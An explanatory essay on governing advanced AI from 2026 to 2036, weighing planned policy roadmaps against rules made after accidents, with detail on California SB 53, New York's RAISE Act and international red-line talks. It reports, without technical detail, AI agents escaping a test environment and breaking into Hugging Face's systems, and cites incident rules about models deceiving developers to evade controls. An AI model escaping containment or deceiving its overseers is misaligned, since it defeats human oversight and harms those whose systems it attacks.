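# Governing advanced AI over ten years: planned milestones or rules made after accidents

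## What the dispute is about

AI governance is the set of laws, technical standards, company commitments and international agreements that determine who may build and release AI systems, and on what conditions. Governance of the most capable systems is still limited, and people who want binding rules disagree about how those rules will come about. One camp sets intermediate goals for policy and institutions and expects to reach them through ordinary legislative work. The other expects little from planning because it thinks companies and governments will act only after an accident has frightened the public.

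Most people who hold this second view offer it as a prediction, often bitterly, and would much prefer to be wrong. Even so, someone who believes it has little reason to spend the next few years lobbying for modest bills, and good reason to draft the law that a parliament might pass in the month after a disaster. The dispute covers the years 2026 to 2036.

### The terms

A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. California wrote the term into law in September 2025 with Senate Bill 53 (SB 53). AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws, defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. "Large" frontier developers, those with yearly revenues above $500 million,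 have heavier duties.

A governance subgoal is an intermediate, checkable result in policy or institutions that makes a larger goal reachable. A roadmap is a set of subgoals with an order, dependencies, and dates or triggers. Mandatory incident reporting is one such subgoal. SB 53 requires a frontier developer to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, and to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Anyone can check whether this duty exists, which is harder with an aspiration like "safe AI", but its existence doesn't show that it reaches far enough. Three of the four kinds of incident the statute lists involve harm that has already happened. Only one can cover a near miss. It applies when a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's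 controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

Incremental policy is change through a series of small laws, rules and standards that adjust existing ones. SB 53 is a fair example. A California Assembly bill analysis described it as a "very light-touch approach" centred on transparency, and as much narrower than its predecessor, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. Incremental policy and roadmaps often go together, but small laws can be passed without anyone planning their order, and a roadmap can include a single very large change.

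The political scientist John Kingdon coined the term "focusing event" in 1984 for a crisis or disaster that pushes a problem onto the government's agenda. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) explains how Thomas Birkland later tightened the definition. Under his version, the event must be sudden and relatively rare, do harm or reveal possible future harm, concentrate that harm on a definable place or community, and become known to policymakers and the public almost simultaneously. An AI-run cyberattack that cut off a country's electricity would qualify. DeLeo and colleagues argue that COVID-19 did not, since it was neither sudden nor unexpected by experts, and it did not stay in one place. By the same reasoning, a slow loss of jobs to AI would not qualify, even if it became large.

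In AI debates, a warning shot is an event serious enough to draw attention to future risks but short of a global catastrophe, roughly as defined in *When have warning shots led to international…*, an essay on the history of such events. The term overlaps with "focusing event" but is not identical to it. For example, a fatal self-driving car crash may focus attention on road safety without making anyone more afraid of AI systems that escape control. The dispute now involves a real case, which OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. AI agents running on its models had escaped a locked test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company (Fortune, *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has*, 2026). Within the week, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, called the break-in a warning shot and urged action "while the warning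 shots are still just warnings" (CNAS newsletter, 27 July 2026).

The term "warning shot" is easy to define circularly. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that people promise to believe in a risk once a warning shot arrives, then count an event as a warning shot only if it has convinced them. Likewise, if an accident counts as a warning shot only when it changes the law, the claim that warning shots lead to regulation can never be false. The definition has to depend on what happened and the danger it pointed to, not on the political result.

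### What the accident-driven view claims

The best-known statement of the view that AI rules will come only after an accident is second-hand. It comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the field's standard textbook, who has warned about advanced AI for many years. In a February 2026 interview covered in NDTV's *Chernobyl-scale disaster warning in AI pioneer Stuart Russell's note to world*, he said that the chief executive of an AI company, whom he did not name, had told him privately that "the best case would be a Chernobyl-scale disaster", because it would get governments to regulate. *Waiting for the AI Chernobyl*, by the historian Nils Gilman, reports a fuller version that Russell told him a few months later. In it, the executive does not expect governments to step in before such a disaster, and thinks that without one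 the world will eventually get something bigger and irreversible.

Russell also told Gilman that Chernobyl killed around four thousand people and cost about a trillion of today's dollars. His examples of an AI disaster on that scale were an engineered pathogen and a cyberattack that takes down a power grid or freezes a country's financial system for weeks, killing people who depend on hospitals and medicine deliveries.

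The anecdote is weaker evidence than its fame suggests, because it is one unnamed person's opinion, reported secondhand. Gilman infers from it that "the industry's own leadership" has reached this conclusion, but a single remark can't support that. Russell did tell NDTV that he had heard from several chief executives, but only that the risk is enormous and that they wish they could stop. Russell himself does not recommend waiting. In September 2026, in NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*, he asked for non-negotiable safety conditions that a system must meet before release, like those that already apply to aeroplanes and medicines.

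The idea is older than the anecdote. Mario Herger, a Silicon Valley trend researcher, wrote in 2021 that AI safety would get priority only after an AI had killed thousands of people or stolen hundreds of billions of euros from a government. He called this an "AI Pearl Harbor" and thought it inevitable because people never take such a danger seriously until it happens (Cuthbertson, 2025, *It's going to take a catastrophic event for AI safety to be*).

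Put this baldly, the view runs together three claims that can be true or false separately:

1. Companies will not pay for serious safety before an incident.
2. Governments will not bind them before an incident.
3. An incident will produce adequate rules.

The claim about companies rests on competition. Gilman describes the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by pressing on whatever the others do, though all would be better off if all stopped. He reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have both said they would stop if everyone else agreed to. But the leading developers wrote and published their own safety frameworks (rules on what they will do when a model reaches a dangerous capability) before any law required it. California's legislature acknowledged this in the preamble to SB 53, but added that not all developers were reporting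 consistently or fully enough to protect the public. So companies do take some safety measures in advance. The claim depends on what counts as "serious", and a fair test would look at measures that make a developer fall behind in the race.

Taken literally, the claim about governments is already false. SB 53 binds frontier developers, carries civil penalties, and passed ten months before the Hugging Face break-in. The federal government has gone further. Anthropic released a model named Fable on 9 June 2026. Bruce Schneier (2026) describes in *Anthropic's Fable and the State of AI* how, three days later, the government used its export-control powers to bar all foreign nationals from the model. Anthropic could not tell foreign nationals from Americans, so it shut off access for everyone. No accident had occurred. According to Gilman, the government acted because the model had shown alarming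 cyberattack abilities in testing. The restrictions lasted a couple of weeks. A narrower version of the claim is harder to dismiss, which is that before an incident, governments will not impose a standing rule strong enough to keep a dangerous model off the market.

*Warning shots* disputes that an accident is needed to create the political will to govern AI, though its author reports that many people say they hope for one. Concern about AI has grown for more than fifteen years without a catastrophe, and very fast since the start of 2026, and job losses alone could create the political will. The author concedes that this might not happen fast enough.

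The accident-driven route depends on the claim that an incident will produce adequate rules, yet this claim gets the least scrutiny. DeLeo and colleagues note that many disasters fail to change the policy agenda, and that a new law after a disaster does not prove that anyone learned from it, since many such laws only send more money to existing programmes. A single event is seldom enough to prompt regulation. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge said in Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) that the July break-in might not do so in isolation, but that it followed several other moments that had alarmed American regulators.

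*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a game-theoretic model of the race, raises a more formal doubt about whether an accident would slow developers down. Each developer compares the payoff from leading with the payoff from following, and the loss from a disaster, D, affects both in the same way. In a simplified version, leading is worth a − D and following is worth b − D, so the choice depends only on whether a is larger than b. An accident that convinces everyone that D is larger than they had thought therefore leaves the pressure to deploy first about the same. It may even increase that pressure, because a developer that trusts its own system more than its rival's now has a stronger reason to deploy first. The exception is an accident severe enough to make governments change the payoffs themselves, for instance by imposing liability.

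If this is right, an accident will not directly reform the companies, and any reform will depend on what governments do next. But the result assumes that the winner takes nearly everything and that a disaster hurts the leader and follower equally. The argument would fail if an accident ruined the developer responsible but not its competitors.

### What the roadmap view claims

The planners' position also consists of three separate claims: that the steps can be identified, that ordinary politics can achieve them, and that they will be taken in time.

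Naming the milestones looks like the easiest part of planning them. *Creating a TAI governance standard*, a proposal on the forum LessWrong, sorts expert recommendations into three high-level goals and nine subgoals, modeled on the United Nations Sustainable Development Goals. ("TAI" is transformative AI, meaning systems that would change society profoundly.) It suggests that an international body could ask nations to meet minimal objectives "by a given time". The list doesn't establish the order in which to pursue the goals, though, and the proposal leaves the detailed mapping of which measures depend on which to later work.

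It is more doubtful that ordinary politics can achieve the steps. Among those that opponents have blocked in the United States, the proposal itself includes a federal executive order on AI, which was repealed, and SB 1047, which was defeated. SB 53 then passed in a reduced form. An optimist sees this as a subgoal reached at the second attempt, but a pessimist will reply that legislators accept a step once it is small enough to put little burden on the industry, and that a hundred such steps may not add up to a rule that could stop a release.

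SB 53 became law less than nine months after it was introduced in January 2025. That was quick, but SB 53 is a modest law in one state, and an earlier attempt had failed. The steps that matter most for the larger goal are probably the slowest.

The two lists directly conflict on only one point, whether governments will bind companies before an incident. On other points, both sides' claims can be true, or both can be false. If ordinary politics is too slow and accidents lead to poor laws, each camp is right about the other's route and neither route works. The two routes can also be combined. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asks which events might serve as warning shots, what can be learned from past cases about turning them into useful change, and how to stage controlled demonstrations that would convince people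 without harming anyone. On this approach, rules would be drafted as part of the roadmap, and an accident would bring the votes to pass them. That is still no reason to wait for an accident, and *Warning shots for AI existential risk* advises policymakers not to. It sets out conditions that an event must meet before it can work as a warning, one of which is that the event must come while prevention is still possible.

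### Why ten years

Because of that condition, the argument depends on when very capable AI arrives, and forecasts fall on both sides of 2036. Cuthbertson reports that estimates for artificial general intelligence, or human-level AI, range from months to decades. In September 2026 several Anthropic employees said publicly that the kind of AI they were building could kill billions of people within the next few years. Cal Newport answered in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI can create superintelligent AI, meaning AI far beyond human ability.

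If the employees are right, legislators following a roadmap have only a handful of sessions to work with. Relying on an accident would require one that comes soon, is small enough to survive, and leaves time to write and enforce a law. If very capable AI arrives well after 2036, both approaches have more time. Legislators can correct weak early laws, and several lesser accidents can together prompt legislation that one alone would not. Someone who expects the later date can therefore be comfortable with incremental policy for non-political reasons, and a good part of the disagreement between planners and sceptics is about forecasts.

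## How a roadmap of governance subgoals is built, and where it can fail

To plan around a governance subgoal, people need to know five things: who must act, what instrument they will use, what counts as done, which other steps it depends on, and what date or event starts it. One published roadmap includes the subgoal "Increase government control of AI", which specifies only who must act, and vaguely. A subgoal such as "by 2028 Congress lets a federal agency stop the release of any model that fails a test for help with biological weapons" specifies nearly all five. It also makes clear that it depends on a test that both the agency and the companies trust.

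*Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review, similarly divides the options into actors, the levers each actor holds, and the pathways through which others can influence whether the actor uses them. Planners easily forget the pathways. If a subgoal requires a law from Congress, someone has to be able to get Congress to pass it, and the dispute over accidents is largely about whether anyone can. According to the review, researchers have done more organised work on describing the problem than on drafting concrete proposals, which may be why so many subgoals are still vague.

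### One subgoal in full: mandatory incident reporting

Incident reporting works only if a legislature requires it, developers file the reports, and a public office reads and acts on them.

The instrument can be anything from a voluntary promise to a statute with penalties. After AI agents broke out of their test environments in 2026, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, called the companies' voluntary reports insufficient and asked for mandatory reporting backed by a power to investigate. That November, Representative Lori Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, to widen the reporting of safety incidents, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Her version would displace only state AI laws that are weaker than the federal one. A federal law that also displaced stronger state laws would complete one step of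 a roadmap but undo another.

It can be hard to judge when a subgoal is complete. The European Union's AI Act already includes a duty to report incidents, so by the simplest test the subgoal is complete there. But according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, the scope of the duty is unclear enough for serious incidents to go unreported. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a public library of software packages, and has not said whether it told the EU's AI Office about a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. A stricter test would check whether the duty works in practice by comparing the incidents that outsiders discover with the reports that developers had already filed.

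Even complete incident reports do little good unless someone can learn from them. In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*, Sean McGregor, a safety researcher who launched a public database of AI incidents, compared AI with aviation. He said customers trust flying far more because the government records accidents and knows how safe each mile is. AI use is harder to measure than miles flown, and without that measure a count of incidents can't be turned into a rate. A reporting law may therefore need a companion rule on usage data.

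The subgoal also depends on conditions that are rarely listed with it. Developers have to monitor their systems well enough to notice an incident, and the office that receives the reports needs staff. Faegre Drinker (2026), a law firm, describes doubts about a voluntary American scheme for sharing software vulnerabilities, and the same doubts would apply to AI incidents. The centre that coordinates the reports may not be able to handle the volume that AI produces, and attackers could target a single platform that holds all the disclosures. Companies in the scheme also relied on a protection from liability that was due to expire on 30 September 2026 unless Congress acted.

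SB 53 uses a threshold of computing power to determine when the duty starts, but this is only a rough proxy for what a model can do. Trahan's draft comes closer to a capability trigger because it adds disclosure and audit rules that cover recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that develops its own successors largely without people. In practice, those rules would not burden anyone until a developer reached that point.

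### How published roadmaps compare

Few roadmaps describe their steps in this much detail. The longest list is in *Creating a Standard for TAI Governance*, the LessWrong proposal modelled on the UN Sustainable Development Goals. Its three goals are to develop the means of creating safe transformative AI, to ensure that deployed systems are safe, and to make society resilient to the disruption they cause. The nine subgoals are:

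1. Develop the technical means to create safe AI.
2. Establish best practices for creating safe AI.
3. Create regulatory visibility, so that governments can see what developers are doing.
4. Increase government control of AI.
5. Secure AI from bad actors.
6. Give frontier developers incentives to create safe AI.
7. Build society's resilience to disruption.
8. Build society's resilience to catastrophe.
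9. Take cross-cutting measures that support several of the other subgoals.

The list was compiled from about 50 overviews of recommended measures by recording every intervention found and grouping the interventions by purpose over three rounds. Six governance experts then reviewed the result. This is a good way to find out what experts recommend, but none of the nine entries has a date or a test of completion, and the ninth is a category for leftovers. The arrows between entries mean only that one element has significant implications for the success of another, not that the second can't start without the first.

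*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, the research agenda of May 2025, has nearly the opposite strengths. Its authors start from the ways in which the world might respond to advanced AI and ask which of them could end well. They describe four scenarios and rate the danger in each. (Lock-in here means a harmful regime or set of values that becomes permanent.)

| Scenario | What happens | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
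|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Countries build the means to stop frontier AI work, and later stop it | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | The US government races to control AI development worldwide | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | Private companies carry on with little intervention | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Countries slow AI down by threatening to sabotage each other's projects | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

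The ratings are the authors' own judgements, and the authors favour the scenario that rates best, though they concede that it is difficult to implement, delays the benefits of AI and is not a complete strategy. The agenda is much better than the LessWrong list at putting steps in order. For example, an "off switch", the technical, legal and institutional machinery for halting AI development on demand, has to exist before anyone can order a halt, so governments can build it while they still disagree about whether to use it. The authors also ask how a country that has started on one of the other three scenarios could move to the one they favour.

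*A Narrow Path* (2024), a plan by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, has three successive phases called safety, stability and flourishing. Countries would first prevent anyone from building superintelligence for about 20 years, then create international institutions to keep the ban from collapsing, and then develop transformative AI under human control. The first phase is the hardest politically, and if it fails, the later phases have little to build on.

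Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) proposes three steps, starting with the easiest: outside evaluators embedded in the companies, coordination across the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step, which it could do on its own. The second requires agreement among rival companies, and the third requires agreement among rival governments.

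A roadmap can also consist of a few laws for one legislature to pass. The Leadership Now Project, an American membership organisation of business leaders, released one in November 2026. As Lau and colleagues summarise it, the group wants mandatory incident reporting, government authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models, and AI liability rules. These measures support each other, but each doesn't strictly depend on the one before. Officials could use incident reports to justify halting a model, and victims could use them as evidence in court, but a liability law would still have some effect if the other two failed.

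### Calendar dates and capability triggers

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* is the clearest example of a roadmap with a deadline. In September 2025, it called on governments to reach an international agreement on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people have now signed it. A red line is a use or behaviour of AI that states would never permit. The organisers' examples include handing nuclear launch decisions to an AI system and building systems that can copy themselves without human authorisation, but they leave the final choice of red lines to scientists and diplomats.

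They also suggested intermediate steps. States could endorse a first set of red lines at the AI summit in India in February 2026. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance could settle on clear and verifiable ones at its July meeting in Geneva. By the end of the year, a General Assembly resolution could invite negotiations, or a group of willing ministers could launch them. But the headline demand was for an enforceable agreement by the end of 2026, and these steps would at most have started negotiations by then. The plan would have missed its own deadline even if every step had gone well.

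Governments now look likely to miss the smaller target as well. Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026) reports that Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, was still pressing for common safety limits in September 2026. On 21 September, 22 political leaders, including those of Germany, Canada and Australia, called for mandatory testing, shared reports of serious incidents, and a possible UN institution to set standards. Their statement is not binding, and Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) does not list the United States or China among the signatories. The next day, Donald Trump told the General Assembly that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

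Then, on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a multilateral framework for managing AI risks at a summit in Barbados. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) and Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) report that he wants states to develop it within a year. dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* quotes him asking them to "begin discussions". So five weeks before the Call's deadline, Guterres was asking for talks to start, and the new date was late 2027.

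Talks on autonomous weapons have gone much the same way. Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for starting negotiations on an agreement. Countries meeting in Geneva in November 2026 instead gave themselves until 2028 to "elaborate" on a possible accord, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, complained that states had agreed to just talk "for the 14th year". Activists say drones that can strike targets independently are already in use in some places.

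A missed deadline still has some value, because campaigners can hold governments to it. The larger weakness of a deadline is that it depends on a forecast. The organisers of the Call justify 2026 partly by a 2024 Google DeepMind evaluation in which experts predicted when AI systems would be able to replicate and spread across the internet on their own. The earliest prediction was late 2025, and the median was 2027. The rule comes too late if this capability arrives before the deadline, and if it arrives long after, opponents will say the rule was needless and may repeal it.

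A rule with a capability trigger doesn't depend on a forecast, because it takes effect only when a model can do a specified thing. The Call's organisers quote an example from OpenAI's safety framework, under which the company is to halt further development of a model with a critical level of cyber-attack ability until it has specified adequate safeguards. The 22 leaders have in mind a similar arrangement for governments, in which an institution would bring governments together when AI systems cross defined thresholds, though the leaders have not said what those thresholds would be.

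That omission points to the main difficulty, which is that somebody has to write the threshold, test for it, and have the authority to declare that a model has crossed it. A developer with a financial stake in the answer is a poor choice. Companies also define critical capabilities differently, and the Call's organisers accept that states would have to harmonise the definitions and make them stricter. Above all, a trigger achieves nothing if the institution that should respond doesn't exist yet, for example if a model crosses the threshold in March and the responsible agency opens in September.

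It seems best for governments to set calendar dates for creating testing laboratories, reporting duties and legal powers, and to bring the strictest rules into force when AI reaches a measured capability. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* proposes a roughly similar plan, except that its halt would begin "if and when there is sufficient political will" rather than on a set date or at a measured capability. Someone who favours making rules after accidents could accept every earlier step of that plan and still argue that only a disaster will produce the political will for the halt.

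### The arithmetic of chained steps

A government might need seven things before it can reliably stop a dangerous release: incident reports, an office that can investigate them, tests that detect the danger, an agreed threshold, the legal power to act, protection against theft of the model, and an understanding with other countries. If all seven are necessary and each has an independent 80% chance of success (an invented figure), the chance of getting them all is 0.8^7, or about 21%.

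Suppose each step also has a fallback that works half the time the step fails. For example, if Congress fails to pass a reporting law, enough states might pass their own. Each step then succeeds with a probability of 0.8 + (0.5 × 0.2) = 0.9, and the whole roadmap with a probability of 0.9^7, or about 48%. The fallbacks more than double the roadmap's chance of success, even though the original steps are no easier.

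Real steps differ in difficulty, which affects where the fallbacks should go. If six steps each have a 95% chance of success and one has a 30% chance, the chance that all seven succeed is about 22%, close to the original figure. A single fallback on the weak step raises that step's chance to 65% and the overall chance to 48%, the same gain that took seven fallbacks before. The same fallback on a strong step would add less than one percentage point to the overall chance. Judging by the UN talks, the weak step is probably the understanding with other countries, so a planner who spreads effort evenly over all seven steps wastes much of it.

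Independence is the least realistic assumption, because the same elections, public mood and corporate lobbying affect all seven steps. Suppose there is a 70% chance of a politically favourable decade, in which each step has a 95% chance of success, and a 30% chance of an unfavourable one, in which each has a 45% chance. Each step's overall chance is still 80%, but the chance of completing all seven rises from 21% to 49%. In the unfavourable decade the full plan succeeds less than 1% of the time, so even perfect execution in the favourable one would leave the total at about 70%. Correlation also weakens fallbacks. If the fallback for a failed federal law needs votes from the same politicians, it will probably fail too.

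Success at one step can also make another less likely. A modest law, for example, may satisfy the public and weaken support for a stronger one. In the extreme case, seven steps could each have an 80% chance of success and yet never all succeed together. The chance that all seven succeed can be anywhere from 0 to 80%, depending on how the steps are related, so a planner who gives only the estimate for each step has said little about the odds of the whole plan.

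The calculation so far treats six successes out of seven as worthless, which is seldom true of policy. On average 5.6 of the seven steps succeed, whatever the correlation between them. If half of a roadmap's value comes from the individual steps and half from completing the set, its expected value in the independent case is about 50% of the maximum, compared with 21% if only the complete set counts. Incident reporting is worth having alone, since it would give customers and regulators safety statistics even if no government gained the power to halt a release. An agreed capability threshold is worth much less if no one has the authority to enforce it. Some steps described as necessary also have substitutes. If any five of the seven would be enough, the chance of success in the independent case is 85%.

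The number of steps also depends partly on how the author presents the plan. A pessimist who splits each step in two and keeps 80% for every piece arrives at 4%. To keep the original estimate, each half needs about an 89% chance of success. Readers of a long chain of discouraging percentages should check whether the author made that adjustment.

### Objections to roadmaps, and the replies

A government could complete every subgoal on its list and still not be safe, because nobody knows which steps would be enough. The LessWrong proposal assumed that achieving its goals would amount to readiness, and a survey of recommendations can't test that assumption. If there is an even chance that the seven steps are enough, the 48% probability falls to 24%. The proposal argues that experts already agree on enough basic measures for governments to begin, while researchers continue to debate what excellent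 preparation would look like. That is a good reason to begin, but a poor one for using the list as a benchmark of a country's readiness, which the proposal also recommends.

Officials can also say a milestone has been met without showing that it has. A US executive order set a deadline of 1 August 2026 for a benchmark for "covered frontier models". According to Faegre Drinker, the date appeared to slip, but the White House later said the work had finished on schedule. The White House did not disclose what the framework contained or who had reviewed it, so outsiders cannot tell whether the milestone was met.

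The usual reply is to build verification into the step itself. The organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* want any treaty to include auditable verification and an independent body to oversee it. In Congress, Senator Warner's Secure AI Development Act would replace the executive order's voluntary access to models with a mandatory review by the National Security Agency, backed by penalties. Either would make it harder to sustain an empty claim that a step is complete, though the public would have trouble checking an intelligence agency's review. A demanding test also gives opponents more to fight, which makes the step less likely to be taken at all.

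No one is accountable for a roadmap as a whole. The Call's organisers acknowledge that AI has no single global authority and would divide enforcement among a treaty, national regulators and an international technical body. Guterres set the 2026 deadline for the weapons negotiations and the one-year target for an AI risk framework, but he leaves office at the end of December 2026, before anyone can hold him to the framework target. The problem exists even within one legislature. Lau and colleagues cite a report that some incoming US House committee leaders lobbied against a select panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions.

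Defenders of a shared standard answer that separate governments can coordinate without anyone in charge if they work from the same list of objectives. One commenter on the *Creating a Standard for TAI Governance* proposal said that countries should do most of the items on its list out of self-interest, without much need for international cooperation. The defenders' answer is convincing for those items, since each government can take responsibility for its own part. It doesn't help with the steps that need other countries, which are probably the most likely to fail.

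In a video message to the Barbados summit, Emmanuel Macron argued that access to markets should depend on accepting the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security, which 18 heads of state and government have signed, dpa-AFX reported. A bloc with enough customers could then impose a rule on foreign developers without waiting for a treaty, as long as those developers would rather comply than lose the market.

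## What incremental policy has achieved so far

Charles Lindblom's *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959) gave the standard account of why governments change policy in small steps. Lindblom, a political scientist, imagined an administrator who has to set policy on inflation. In theory, the administrator would rank every relevant value, such as full employment, reasonable business profits and the protection of small savings, and then rate every possible policy against that ranking. Lindblom called this the root method and thought it workable only for very simple problems. For harder ones, he said, officials use the branch method, or "successive limited comparisons". They compare a few policies that differ slightly from the current one, pick one, see what happens and compare again.

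Lindblom thought that officials were often right to change policy in small steps, because they can rely on experience with similar policies and correct a mistake before it does lasting damage. He also thought that this method neglects fewer interests than it seems to, because almost every important interest has a watchdog group.

Both arguments for incremental policy are weaker for AI. Correcting mistakes as they appear works only if they are visible and reversible, and the people who fear advanced AI most are worried about a mistake that is neither visible nor reversible. Developers have trade associations to watch over their interests, but the future victims of an accident don't know that they will be victims. Yehezkel Dror, an early critic of incrementalism, argued in *Muddling Through: "Science" or Inertia?* (1964) that small steps are enough only when present policy is broadly satisfactory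 and neither the problem nor the available remedies change much. Frontier AI does not meet at least the second of these conditions.

Lindblom's account can, though, be checked against the record as a description of how governments behave. If it is accurate, new AI laws should closely resemble existing ones, lose their most novel parts before they pass, and be amended often.

### The main measures

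The last column of the table lists provisions that earlier drafts contained or that a stronger law would have.

| Measure | Proposed | Passed | In force | Main duties | Top penalty | Missing from the final text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | April 2021 | May 2024 | August 2024, in stages | Test the most capable models, reduce serious risks, report incidents | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The strictest duties for smaller general-purpose models |
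| California SB 1047 | February 2024 | August 2024 | Never (vetoed September 2024) | Keep the ability to shut models down, have yearly audits, hold back unreasonably dangerous models | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, 30% for repeats | Criminal penalties for lying to the state |
| California SB 53 | January 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model, report incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation | Audits, fines of $10 million, most near misses |
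| New York RAISE Act | March 2025 | June 2025, amended March 2026 | January 2027 | Much as in SB 53, but report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, $3 million for repeats | Audits, fines of up to $30 million, a ban on unreasonably dangerous releases |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2025 (bill number only) | May 2026 | January 2027, frameworks and audits from 2028 | Much as in New York, plus a yearly independent audit | $1 million, $3 million for repeats | Any power to block a release |
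| California SB 813 | February 2025 | August 2026 | January 2027 | None for developers; the state designates expert auditors | Auditors can lose their designation | A state AI safety commission |
| California AB 1405 | February 2025 | August 2026 | Register by January 2029 | None for developers; auditors must register | Removal from the register | A 2027 start |
| China's rules on algorithms, generative AI and human-like services | August 2021, April 2023, December 2025 | December 2021, July 2023, 2026 | March 2022, August 2023, July 2026 | Register algorithms and assess security before offering some public services | Suspension of the service | A guarantee that training data are accurate |

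### From SB 1047 to SB 53

SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, went further than any frontier AI law that an American state has enacted since. The California Legislature's *SB 1047* would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, and would have required them to have a yearly independent audit from January 2026. Developers would also have needed the ability to turn off the models under their direct control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

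In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Governor Gavin Newsom (2024) objected mainly to the bill's scope. He argued that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, so it might give the public a false sense of security while smaller, specialised models became just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied regardless of whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. But he agreed with the bill's author that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur before taking action".

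A year after vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom signed SB 53, which also applies only to very large models and is stricter with large companies. Trade associations opposed it with the argument he had used against SB 1047. They cited DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, as a small company with a powerful model, and quoted a warning against company-size thresholds from the expert group Newsom had appointed after the veto. Since he signed anyway, SB 1047's scope was probably less of an obstacle to his approval than the duties it placed on developers.

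Most of those duties were gone by then. According to the California State Assembly's committee analysis, *SB 53*, a July 2025 version of the bill only asked developers to disclose whether they could shut a model down. A later analysis, the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), lists changes legislators made shortly before the final vote. They cut the top fine from $10 million to $1 million and deleted independent audits that would have started in 2030. They also removed whistleblower protection for contractors and the attorney general's power to adjust by regulation which developers the law covers.

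A less noticeable amendment narrowed several kinds of reportable incident to those that cause harm. As a result, SB 53 covers few near misses, and the amendment may turn out to be the most damaging concession. The Hugging Face break-in, for example, probably didn't meet California's definition of a critical safety incident. The one category that can cover a near miss excludes deception in a test designed to provoke it, and the agents had started out inside a test. A lawyer could argue that the exclusion doesn't apply because the test was designed to provoke hacking rather than deception, but whether an incident must be reported shouldn't depend on that argument.

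The trade associations still opposed the bill unless legislators weakened it further. They called a $1 million fine excessive for what might be a paperwork error and wanted 60 days to correct any violation. For the smallest company that counts as a large developer, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue.

Both sides of the dispute can cite Anthropic's reasons for supporting SB 53. The company wrote that the bill would formalise what it and many other developers already did, which suggests that the law changed very little. But it also warned that, without the law, competition might push developers to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes. If that is right, SB 53 will have most of its effect in later years, by preventing companies from dropping promises that were once voluntary.

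### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act lost many of the same provisions by a different procedure. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes Governor Kathy Hochul complaining that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed it in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it. The New York Law Journal (2025) reports that Hochul often does this instead of vetoing a bill, and describes heavy lobbying by technology companies.

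New York's amended RAISE Act replaces the original text with one that closely follows California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendment cut maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Legislators had already removed independent audits from an earlier draft. The version they passed in June 2025 banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, much as SB 1047 would have done. The amended act drops this ban.

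New York improved on California in some respects. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours and pay for the office that supervises them. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* adds that the state's Department of Financial Services can issue regulations under the act and may consider further reporting and publication requirements. The department can therefore tighten the rules without another vote in the legislature. This is probably the best part of the law for anyone who expects AI to change faster than legislators can act.

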